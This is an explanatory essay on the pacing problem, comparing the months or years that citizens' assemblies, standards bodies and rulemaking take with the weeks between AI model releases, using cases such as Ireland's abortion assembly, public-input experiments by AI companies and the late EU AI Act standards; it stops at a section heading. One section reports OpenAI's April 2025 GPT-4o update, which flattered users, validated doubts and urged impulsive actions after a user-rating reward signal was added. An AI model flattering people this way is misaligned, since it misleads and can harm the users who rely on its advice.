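# Matching slow public deliberation to fast AI model releases

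## How far does deliberation lag behind model releases?

Companies that develop large AI models release a new or updated version every few weeks or months, either replacing the earlier version or offering both. Democratic societies take longer to settle contested rules. They convene citizens, write technical standards and consult on regulations, which can take from several months to most of a decade. These procedures exist partly to secure legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision as binding even when they disagree with it.

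Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. How serious the problem is for AI depends on how long public procedures take, how often models change, and, though people discuss this less, how often a change in a model matters to the decision at hand. Citizens' assemblies, standards bodies and rulemaking agencies do much of the slow deliberation.

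### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group, chosen by lottery to mirror the population, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counted 716 deliberative processes with randomly selected members, including assemblies and smaller groups, in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023.

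A citizens' assembly, the full-scale form of public deliberation, takes about a year. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD study of 289 cases, Česnulaitytė found that assemblies averaged 90 people and 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks, though these averages come from only six cases. The far more common citizens' jury or panel averaged about 34 people and 4.1 days of meetings over five weeks.

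Members spend much of that time learning. They first hear from experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and they can usually ask for more witnesses or information, which is one reason organisers spread the meetings over many weekends. Then they weigh the options, draft recommendations and vote on them. The commissioning authority receives a report and is expected to respond to it.

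Organisers also need time to prepare before the first meeting. In another chapter of the same study, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that 48% of the cases with data needed 12 weeks or more to prepare agendas and materials, and 98% needed at least five. Recruitment by a two-stage lottery, in which organisers send out thousands of invitations and then draw a balanced group from those who accept, took three to eight weeks, but it can overlap with this preparation. A jury of average length with 12 weeks of preparation therefore takes about four months. Nearly all these bodies only advise, so a government or parliament still has to act on their recommendations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also reproduce a checklist for organisers that classes an issue that "requires an immediate response" as unsuitable for public deliberation.

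### Standards bodies

A technical standard sets out in detail how to make, test or manage something. In the European Union, a firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once that standard has been officially referenced. The explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists six steps for producing one: the European Commission formally requests it, the European standards organisations draft it, an enquiry is held, a formal vote follows, the standards organisation publishes it, and the Commission carries out its own assessment and publication.

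Critics say European standards take eight years on average. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026), a reply from the two organisations that draft them, cites a Commission evaluation with a lower figure of 6.1 years from request to official citation. By the organisations' own count for 2024, drafting took 3.1 years for "homegrown" standards and 4.4 years for others. In a follow-up document, CEN-CENELEC attributes another 1.7 years to the Commission's preparation and adoption of the request, during which drafting cannot begin. The phase figures and the total come from different datasets and do not add up exactly. The organisations also have a reputation to protect, but even they cite a total of about six years. The standards for the EU's AI Act are late even by their own timetable.

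International standards have shorter official timelines. A planning sheet from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, gives committees at most three years by default and two on an accelerated track. The late drafts need approval from two thirds of the participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Before any of this starts, the national bodies on the relevant committee vote on the proposal for three months, which is longer than some model versions stay in service. At least five of those bodies must actively support the work and nominate experts.

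### Rulemaking agencies

Rulemaking is how a government agency turns a statute into detailed binding rules, usually after public comment. Researchers have measured it most thoroughly in the United States, where an agency proposes a rule, invites comments and publishes a final version. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules. According to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), the statute governing rulemaking sets no minimum comment period, but an executive order recommends at least 60 days, and the White House review generally finishes within 90. Together, these two stages can take about five months.

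Estimates of how long the whole rulemaking process takes differ by years. At the short end, Cato Institute researchers examined 361 rules issued between 2005 and 2014, each with an economic effect of $100 million or more. The median time from a rule's first appearance in the government's list of planned regulations to final publication was 401 days, and 46% took less than a year. At the long end, Medical Xpress (2014) reported a study of the most important rules the Food and Drug Administration published in 2000–12, which took a median of 7.3 years. Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) gives an average of 3.4 years for economically significant rules completed in 2015, and its *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) puts the longer-run average at 2.4 years. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 16 rules took about four years on average, ranging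 from one year to nearly 14, though GAO cautioned that the sample did not represent all agencies.

Two of these organisations had positions to defend. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, holds that agencies regulate too readily, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants protective rules sooner. Their numbers conflict less than their conclusions do, because one reports a median and the other a mean, and the distribution has a long tail of slow rules. Even in the Cato Institute's sample, 40 of the 361 rules took more than five years. Times also vary by agency. The median rule from the body that runs Medicare and Medicaid took just over a year, while the four rules from the workplace safety agency averaged a decade.

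Administrative lawyers have long argued about whether procedure causes the delays, an effect they call "ossification". The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), describes a statistical study by Jason and Susan Yackee of 14,495 federal rules that agencies initiated between 1988 and 2006. The Yackees estimated that agencies finished most of them well within two years. They also found that White House review was associated with faster completion, except among a minority of rules that had already stalled for other reasons. The legal scholar Richard Pierce disagreed in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, which points out that agencies rarely meet statutory deadlines. Both findings can be true, because a typical rule can take under two years and still miss its deadline. The Yackees' main measure also starts at the published proposal, so it leaves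 out the time an agency spent preparing it.

Which of these figures suits AI is a matter of judgement. A first AI rule would cover a contested technology and face opposition from well-funded companies, so it is probably more like a workplace safety rule than a Medicare one. Political priority can speed up rulemaking. The Cato Institute counted 61 major final rules under the 2010 financial reform and health insurance laws by the end of 2012, though it also argued that the hurry made the analysis worse.

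### How often models change

Developers change the models the public uses either by launching a new one or by altering one already in service and keeping its name. A new model comes with a name and an announcement, and for its big launches OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also publishes a "system card" that describes its safety testing. When a developer alters an existing model, users may notice only that the answers have changed.

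Updates of the second kind can be frequent because they repeat only the later stages of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers start from a pre-trained base model, tune it on examples of good responses, and then run reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An update often bundles many small adjustments that different teams have tested separately. The company can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, which takes hours and requires no training.

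By the same account, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, or roughly one every ten weeks. An agency or standards committee that covered several developers would see changes much more often.

Customers can further shorten the time available for scrutiny. *The 30-Day problem* (Enow, 2026) describes a January 2026 Pentagon directive that requires the US military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which is half the comment period that the executive order recommends for a single regulation.

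### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released and withdrew one of these updates before any public body could have met to discuss it. The company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Users found the new version sycophantic. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that the update was "overly flattering or agreeable". A few days later, it added in a fuller account that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million active users.

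The April version was withdrawn about five days after its rollout began. Almost every deliberative process in the OECD's data needed at least five weeks before its members could meet. A body convened to judge the April version would have met after it was no longer available.

OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings tend to favour agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened the main one, which had held flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both gave good results. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the model because the other results were favourable.

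The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A slow public process could have produced such a norm years earlier, and the delay would have done no harm. The failure was in checking a particular version against the norm in the days before launch, which a body that meets every few weeks cannot do. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to announce even subtle updates. The second promise matters to people outside the company because they cannot deliberate about changes they don't know about.

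The episode is also somewhat reassuring, because the company reversed its mistake in a day with no regulator involved. It could do this because software, unlike a dam, can be restored to an earlier version. But it acted quickly because users could see the fault and it was willing to fix it. A slower harm would have been harder to see, and the company would have been less willing to fix a harm that benefited it.

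### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote about the pacing problem in 2011, and included robotics and biotechnology among the troublesome technologies. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), by Tekla Emborg, applies his argument to the EU's AI Act and finds a clear example in the law's drafting. The Commission's 2021 proposal addressed AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. A factual assumption behind the draft then stopped being true while legislators were working on it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and in the last weeks of 2023 negotiators were still arguing about how the law should treat the models behind such products.

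Collingridge's dilemma, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge, explains why it is hard for governments to start sooner. As *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) summarises it, a technology is easiest to shape before its consequences are fully known, and once they are visible it is deeply embedded and harder to control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes a very similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

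The GPT-4o case shows both halves of Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. The use that made flattery dangerous was therefore hard to foresee when the model launched, even for the company with the best view of it. By the time the danger was plain, many people had come to rely on the product for such advice. The dilemma concerns changes like undoing that habit among hundreds of millions of users, which is harder than rolling back a version.

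Liu, who writes about AI in robots, distinguishes between observational and institutional lag. Observational lag is the time before authorities can reliably see that something has changed. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as an enforceable obligation or a formal review; public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. The durations given above for assemblies, standards and rules cover only institutional lag, and observational lag may be considerable for silent updates.

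### Does the lag matter for every decision?

Comparing the pace of deliberation with the pace of model releases arguably exaggerates the problem, because much law does not depend on the technology. A statute against fraud covers both forged letters and machine-written messages, and legislatures do not have to amend it when a developer releases a new version. General laws like this are already in force while slower bodies deliberate. Liu chose an alarming title but accepts that governance lag "does not imply a regulatory vacuum".

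The objection is right about rules that concern outcomes, such as whether somebody was deceived or injured. It is weaker for rules that define the technology, set a capability threshold or specify a testing method, because new releases can make these outdated, as happened with the first draft of the AI Act. How much the lag matters therefore depends on how well the facts behind a decision hold up from one release to the next.

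The effect of the delay depends on how likely each release is to overturn a factual premise of the decision. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a public process takes 18 months, or 78 weeks, and a relevant release occurs every seven weeks, so the process spans about 11 releases. If each release independently has a 5% chance of overturning the premise, the premise has a 0.95^11, or about 57%, chance of still being true when the participants report. If the chance per release is 0.2% instead, the premise survives with probability 0.998^11, or about 98%, and the delay hardly matters.

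A claim about what current models cannot do is a fragile premise. Bengio and colleagues report that within a single year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a human under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. A claim that people want to know whether they are talking to a machine is presumably much less fragile, because it concerns people.

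The same arithmetic applies to the measured durations, with the seven-week interval held fixed and releases rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Procedure | Length | Releases spanned | Premise survives at 5% risk per release | Premise survives at 0.2% risk per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury or panel, meetings only (average) | 5 weeks | 1 | 95% | over 99% |
| Citizens' assembly, meetings only (average) | 47 weeks | 7 | 70% | 99% |
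| Economically significant US rule (median, 2005–2014) | 401 days | 8 | 66% | 98% |
| Illustrative process | 18 months | 11 | 57% | 98% |
| European harmonised standard, request to citation (average) | 6.1 years | 45 | 10% | 91% |
| Most important FDA rules (median, 2000–12) | 7.3 years | 54 | 6% | 90% |

Whether a premise survives the process depends much more on the kind of premise than on moderate changes in speed. Cutting the 18-month process to 47 weeks raises a fragile premise's chance of surviving from 57% to 70%, while a durable premise has a 98% chance over the full 18 months. Slower releases help about as much as the shorter process. At GPT-4o's rate of one major update every ten weeks, the 18 months would span eight releases, and the fragile premise would have a 66% chance of surviving. For a premise to have a 90% chance of lasting through 11 releases, the risk per release has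 to stay below about 1%.

Real decisions usually rest on several premises, which compounds the risk when those premises are fragile. If the premises are independent, three that each have a 57% chance of still holding will all hold less than one time in five, while ten at 98% will all hold about four times in five. The model also assumes that every release carries the same risk, although most change little and an occasional one changes a great deal. Nor does it account for participants revising their work, which they can do if someone tells them of a change halfway through and the procedure leaves room for it.

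## What does slow deliberation provide, and can it be shortened?

A company can survey a thousand people online before its next release. Whether their answers deserve the same standing as an assembly's recommendations depends on what the assembly does with its extra months. Organisers spend part of that time on invitations, venues and paperwork, and they could shorten this part without much loss. Members spend the rest learning about a subject most of them have never studied, and some change their minds.

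### Three tests of legitimacy

Scholars of the European Union have long argued over whether its decisions are legitimate, and their vocabulary fits AI rules fairly well. In 1999 the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on who took part in making a rule and how far it responds to their concerns, while output legitimacy depends on whether the rule solves the problem. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) traces both terms to systems theorists, who described politics as a system that takes in citizens' demands and produces decisions, but wrote little about how those demands become decisions.

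Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens within the decision-making process. Decision-makers must answer for what they decide, citizens need access to information, and organised groups need a way to be heard. Schmidt also includes efficiency, so a procedure loses legitimacy if it is so slow that its answer comes too late to matter.

A rule about how a chatbot should behave passes the input test if the participants resemble the people it will affect. It passes the throughput test if the participants had decent information and a fair hearing, and if outsiders can trace how their views became the final text. It passes the output test if it works once a developer applies it.

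Scharpf considered both input and output necessary, but concluded that the EU had to concentrate on output because Europeans lacked a strong collective identity. An AI company with users all over the world could make the same argument and ask people to judge it by its products. Schmidt (2019) concluded in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* that throughput is indispensable but cannot substitute for input or output. By that reasoning, if a company consults the wrong people, running the consultation well cannot make up for it.

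### What each stage of an assembly is for

Recruitment by lottery helps meet the input test because it stops the keenest and best-organised people from taking all the places. People who decline the invitation can still skew the result.

The learning stage and hearings with opposing experts serve throughput, because members cannot fairly consider arguments they have never met. They also serve output, since people who know only one side may recommend something unworkable. Organisers have much power through their choice of witnesses, so it matters that members can call others.

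In small-group discussion, members have to give reasons to people who may disagree, and a facilitator keeps the most confident from dominating. Drafting and voting then turn the discussion into a text that members recognise as theirs, with a published count of how many supported each part. Both stages mainly serve throughput. Drafting also affects output, because a vague recommendation is hard to apply.

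*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tasks in a deliberation by what participants lose when software takes them over. They lose almost nothing when it handles transcription, translation, captioning and scheduling. When it drafts a first summary or filters questions for experts, it does some of their thinking, but they can still challenge the result. Deliberation loses its benefit when software takes over facilitation, making sense of the discussion, or the encounter with another person. Practitioners in the paper described feeding transcripts to a language model and presenting the summary to the group as "what you said", which put a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions.

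Chwalisz and colleagues care about this partly because they think assemblies train citizens. They hypothesize that decisions are more legitimate when participants have exercised the abilities that assemblies train. Several of them work for DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies. An agency that needs a sound rule by spring may regard civic training as a side benefit. Chwalisz and colleagues also admit that they have no single answer to the hardest case, in which a tool produces a better recommendation that the members understand but could not have written. Their sorting of tasks is useful even to someone who doubts the hypothesis.

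### How long Ireland took to change its abortion law

From 1983 the Irish constitution gave an unborn child a right to life equal to its mother's, which prevented parliament from legalising most abortions. After avoiding the subject for years, politicians handed it to a citizens' assembly in 2016.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | Parliament votes to set up the assembly |
| 15 October 2016 | The 99 members and their chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, hold their first meeting |
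| 26 November 2016 to 23 April 2017 | Members spend five weekends on abortion and vote at the end of the last |
| 29 June 2017 | The assembly publishes its report |
| September to December 2017 | A parliamentary committee examines the recommendations |
| 25 May 2018 | Voters approve the constitutional change by 66.4% |
| 20 December 2018 | The president signs the new abortion law |

A polling company recruited the members to match the electorate by age, sex, region and social class. They heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, and listened to recordings of women describing their own experiences. In the final ballots, 87% voted against keeping the constitutional clause as it was, and 64% wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reason, most of them with a time limit. The referendum result a year later was close to that second figure. The referendum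 asked a different question after a long campaign, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but their closeness suggests the assembly's views were not far from the public's.

The five weekends spanned 21 weeks, while the whole process took 29 months from parliament's vote to the signed law. Halving the meeting period would have brought the law forward by about ten weeks, or 8% of the total. Twenty months passed between the members' last vote and the president's signature. Little of that time was idle, because a committee of elected politicians tested the recommendations and then the whole electorate voted, which gave the change an input legitimacy that 99 people could not supply. Most AI rules need no constitutional amendment and could move faster after the members' vote. Even so, a government that wants a quicker result should examine the stages on either side of the meetings before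 it cuts the meetings.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate shows how weak follow-up can limit what a deliberation achieves. Its 150 members met between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". The main resulting law, enacted in August 2021, weakened or omitted many of them. When the members met again to assess the government's response, they rated it 3.3 out of 10 on average. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, cites the Irish and French assemblies as evidence that the means for public deliberation on AI already exist, though only the Irish members got most of what they recommended.

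### Standing assemblies

A standing assembly saves the time a government spends creating a new body for each question. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community set up such a system in 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens, whose members rotate, chooses the topics and selects a new assembly by lottery for each one. The parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them.

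A standing panel saves the most time by returning to the same subject, because staff can update a briefing on AI more quickly than they can write a new one. Keeping members on call saves less, because organisers can usually recruit while they prepare the evidence. A citizens' jury of average length takes 17 weeks, with 12 for preparation and five for meetings. If a standing panel cut preparation to five weeks, about the least that any organiser in the OECD's data managed, it could report in ten weeks without losing any meeting time. That matches the average gap between OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o. The five-week figure is an assumption, and a surprising new capability might need a briefing from scratch.

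Long terms weaken input legitimacy, because members come to know more than the public they are supposed to mirror and lobbyists learn who they are. Rotation limits both effects, but every newcomer has to learn the basics. The Belgian arrangement keeps experienced members on the council and has newcomers make the recommendations, so it saves the time needed to set up a new body but little of the time needed for learning.

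The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report recommending that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day event that the university calls a "stakeholder assembly". It had 99 participants, the same number as in Ireland, drawn from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They covered skills, computing infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. People who already know a field can cover that much in a day, but they aren't representative of the population.

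### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

AI companies have tried to get public input much faster, usually by dropping the meetings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-documented early attempt in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI uses to judge which of two answers is better. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked members of the public to write a constitution.

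The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, and each participant had to cast 30 votes before proposing any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and material outside the scope. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each (the paper gives the average as 34).

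To choose the winners, the researchers did not simply count votes. They used software to sort participants into groups with similar voting patterns, which produced two groups of 708 and 386 people. Each statement's score, its "group-aware consensus", was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get in. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agree with a statement, it has the support of about 76% of all participants, but it fails because its score is only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that the exercise amounts to a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because multiplying the two groups' agreement rates lets a large minority block a majority, though a minority too small or scattered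 to form its own group can't do this.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's existing one, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas, and the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. This counts in favour of the method, judged by its output, although the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

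The exercise was weakest on learning. In pilot runs, people who knew nothing about generative AI gave poor data, and the researchers screened them out after attempts to educate them did not solve the problem. An assembly would have spent its first weekends teaching them. Screening saved that time but narrowed the sample, so a shortcut in throughput weakened input. Participants also didn't have to face a conflict between two principles they liked. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model, while an assembly's members would have spent much of their time on them.

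### OpenAI's ten teams and its later surveys

OpenAI began a similar programme in the spring of 2023. It gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says there were nearly 1,000 applicants. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results and interviewed several teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. OpenAI had asked for methods that could run online with at least 500 people, and most teams built something close to Polis.

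Some of the exceptions preserved parts of deliberation that voting leaves out. One team put groups of three or four strangers on video calls with an AI facilitator. The facilitator could be clumsy, but participants mostly enjoyed the calls and reported learning from them. Another team doubted that general principles were much use and asked people to choose between answers to specific cases, such as what a chatbot should tell someone whose guest will not leave. OpenAI noticed that people anxious about AI seemed less willing to take part, which is a serious gap in the input to a decision about AI.

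Moats and Ganguly also describe a small discussion they held with teachers in Kolkata. They expected the teachers to object that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western, but the teachers were more worried that students across the country would learn to predict the questions if every school used the same tool. A vote on prepared statements would probably have missed this concern, because the organisers hadn't thought of it. One informal focus group proves little, but it shows why assemblies let members question how a problem is framed.

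The teams' work did not immediately change OpenAI's rules. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a fuller exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four chatbot answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers by its own reading of the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

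The 80% agreement rate is weaker evidence of public consent than it looks. It measures how often people agreed with one model's interpretation of a document, on prompts OpenAI selected. People also judged each answer separately, so someone who favoured allowing erotica did not have to consider children's safety at the same time. OpenAI acknowledges this and says better methods would need "more time for deliberation".

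### Meta's forums and Anthropic's interviews

Meta kept more of the deliberation. In 2022 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team on a forum about harassment in virtual reality. Landemore reports that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in small online discussions. Two more forums, on generative AI, drew over 1,000 people each in 2023 and 2024. Participants considered how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep data.

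In Stanford's deliberative polls, participants read a balanced briefing, discuss it in moderated groups, question experts and answer the same survey before and after. The event usually takes a few days. The two surveys measure whether people changed their minds, which a single online vote cannot do. The format keeps most of the learning but leaves out drafting recommendations together. Of the companies' exercises, Meta's forums are the best evidence that deliberation can be both short and large.

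Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The AI interviewer asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Many people first talked about productivity, then about time with their families when the interviewer asked why productivity mattered. A good follow-up question can therefore prompt some reflection within a single conversation. But participants didn't hear from opposing experts or each other, so nothing challenged the views they arrived at.

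The sample also consisted of people who had chosen to use the product. For a second survey, the same company had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans, weighted to match the population (Anthropic, 2026). Across the whole sample, 64% worried about job losses and 56% about becoming too dependent on AI, compared with 54% and 46% of those who used AI at work every day. A consultation of keen users can thus understate public worry by about ten percentage points on some questions, however many people it includes.

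Using AI to process the answers adds another risk. Anthropic's software assigned each person's hopes to one main category, and a model's own outlook may affect how it sorts them. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 leading models, which found that their apparent values were often more extreme than those of average respondents in an 88-country survey. She still wants a fast AI-run consultation first, with slower assemblies correcting it afterwards.

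### Can an AI mediator do the work of discussion?

The most ambitious shortcut is to automate the search for agreement. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate, writes statements that a divided group can accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

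Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts possible group statements, perhaps 32. A separate model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predictions using a ranked-choice voting rule to find the likely favourites. Members then rank those favourites themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system revises the winning statement, and members vote again. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later article by members of the same team, puts the time at about 15 minutes per question.

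Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. Disagreement also fell in groups that used the AI, but not in groups that discussed the question without a mediator.

People can evidently shift their views in a quarter of an hour, which counts against the idea that this takes months of meetings. The experiment doesn't show why they shifted. Participants may have understood each other better, or they may have found a fluent compromise attractive. The procedure has no stage for hearing evidence, so they could not have learned much about the subject. That may not matter much for a question like the voting age, where most people know the basic facts, but it would matter for how a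 model should respond to signs of a mental health crisis.

The time saved was also mostly drafting time, since the machine wrote a statement in seconds and a human mediator needed several minutes. That speed makes it possible to mediate thousands of groups at once, but it would shorten a 19-day assembly only slightly. An assembly could use the machine to draft statements after its members had heard the experts, and lose little.

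The system also raises fairness problems. The later article warns that the ranking model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, who would then have less influence without knowing it. After the round of criticism, the system gave minority views more than proportional weight, which some may welcome but the participants had not chosen. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such tools. A parliament that cannot check how the software weighed people's views has to trust the company that made it.

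### Did the developers act on the results?

Anthropic has made limited use of the public input it collected. After the 2023 exercise, it added one principle from the public constitution, on accessibility for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It did not repeat the process when it replaced the whole document in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new version with advice from outside experts and the model itself. Anthropic wrote that the 81,000 interviews inform how it builds Claude and that it is designing further research around people's concerns, but it did not name any rule it had changed because of the interviews.

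OpenAI went further in 2025, when it adopted some of the changes that its survey suggested, deferred others and set aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility". It published the data, so outsiders can check part of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment. But collecting opinions quickly did not lead to quick decisions. More than two years passed between the 2023 funding call and the first changes that OpenAI credited to this work, not much less than Ireland took to change its abortion law. The comparison is a little unfair because the early programme was research with no deadline.

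OpenAI had fairly good reasons for overruling participants. Its reviewers considered dangers that no individual prompt would reveal, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political manipulation. But participants could have weighed those dangers too if someone had explained them. Leaving out the learning stage saved OpenAI time and gave it grounds for not treating participants' answers as binding.

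Several teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 told Moats and Ganguly that the company let them work as they liked but did not seem very interested in their findings. Moats and Ganguly also quote the civic technologist Marci Harris, who calls consultations with nothing at stake "market research". The public may take a similar view. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts.

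A company could answer part of this criticism without slowing down. Before consulting anyone, it could promise to respond to each recommendation by a fixed date and to give reasons for any it rejects, as the Belgian parliament has to.

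## What happened when Europe's AI standards were late?

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to meet them by following technical standards, but by that date the European standards bodies had published only one, and it did not yet have legal effect. A law postponing the duties came into force on 27 July.

### Why the AI Act depends on standards

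The postponed duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, identifies people from their faces or helps to run critical infrastructure. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, come under separate rules and a code of practice. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage risks, look for bias in their data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and make the systems accurate, robust and secure. The Act sets out these duties in general terms, with no maximum error rate for a hiring tool and no test for robustness.

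Since 1985, EU legislators have put the "essential requirements" in product laws and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it values standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. Standards bodies can also revise their documents without a change in the law, which should suit a technology that changes quickly.

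Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do are presumed to comply. Without a standard, a company has the same duties but must work out how much accuracy or oversight is enough, and a regulator may later disagree. Small companies are less able than large ones to pay lawyers and auditors to reduce that risk.

Existing standards were not adequate substitutes. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a route to compliance because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's. BSI (2026), Britain's national standards body, compared that standard and ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with the Act's list of quality management requirements for companies and found that neither matched it.

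As a fallback, the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but was not planning to write such specifications, though it might issue guidance. The committee caused the delay, but companies had nothing to use in place of the standards partly because the Commission chose not to write a substitute.

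### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally asked them for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before legislators adopted the AI Act. The committee's experts therefore began writing technical details while the law's text was still changing.

The request set a deadline of April 2025, according to the committee secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), which left 23 months for the work. CEN and CENELEC take 3.1 years on average to draft a standard they develop themselves, by their own figures, so they had accepted a deadline that they would normally miss. In April 2025 they conceded that the work would run into 2026. Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* also quoted Sven Stevenson of the Dutch data protection authority, who had warned the previous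 December that "time is starting to run out".

The Commission then issued a second request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the duties were to begin. Even if the committee had met that deadline, the Commission would have had no time to assess the standards and companies no time to adapt. By September 2025 the secretariat expected the first standards in the second half of 2026.

The secretariat said the standards were late because they were complex and the first of their kind, and because participants from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus. It added that public interest in AI had brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard. These newcomers probably made the committee more representative but also slower. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they also found faults in the standards' level of technical detail, scope and structure,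 and in how they fitted together.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

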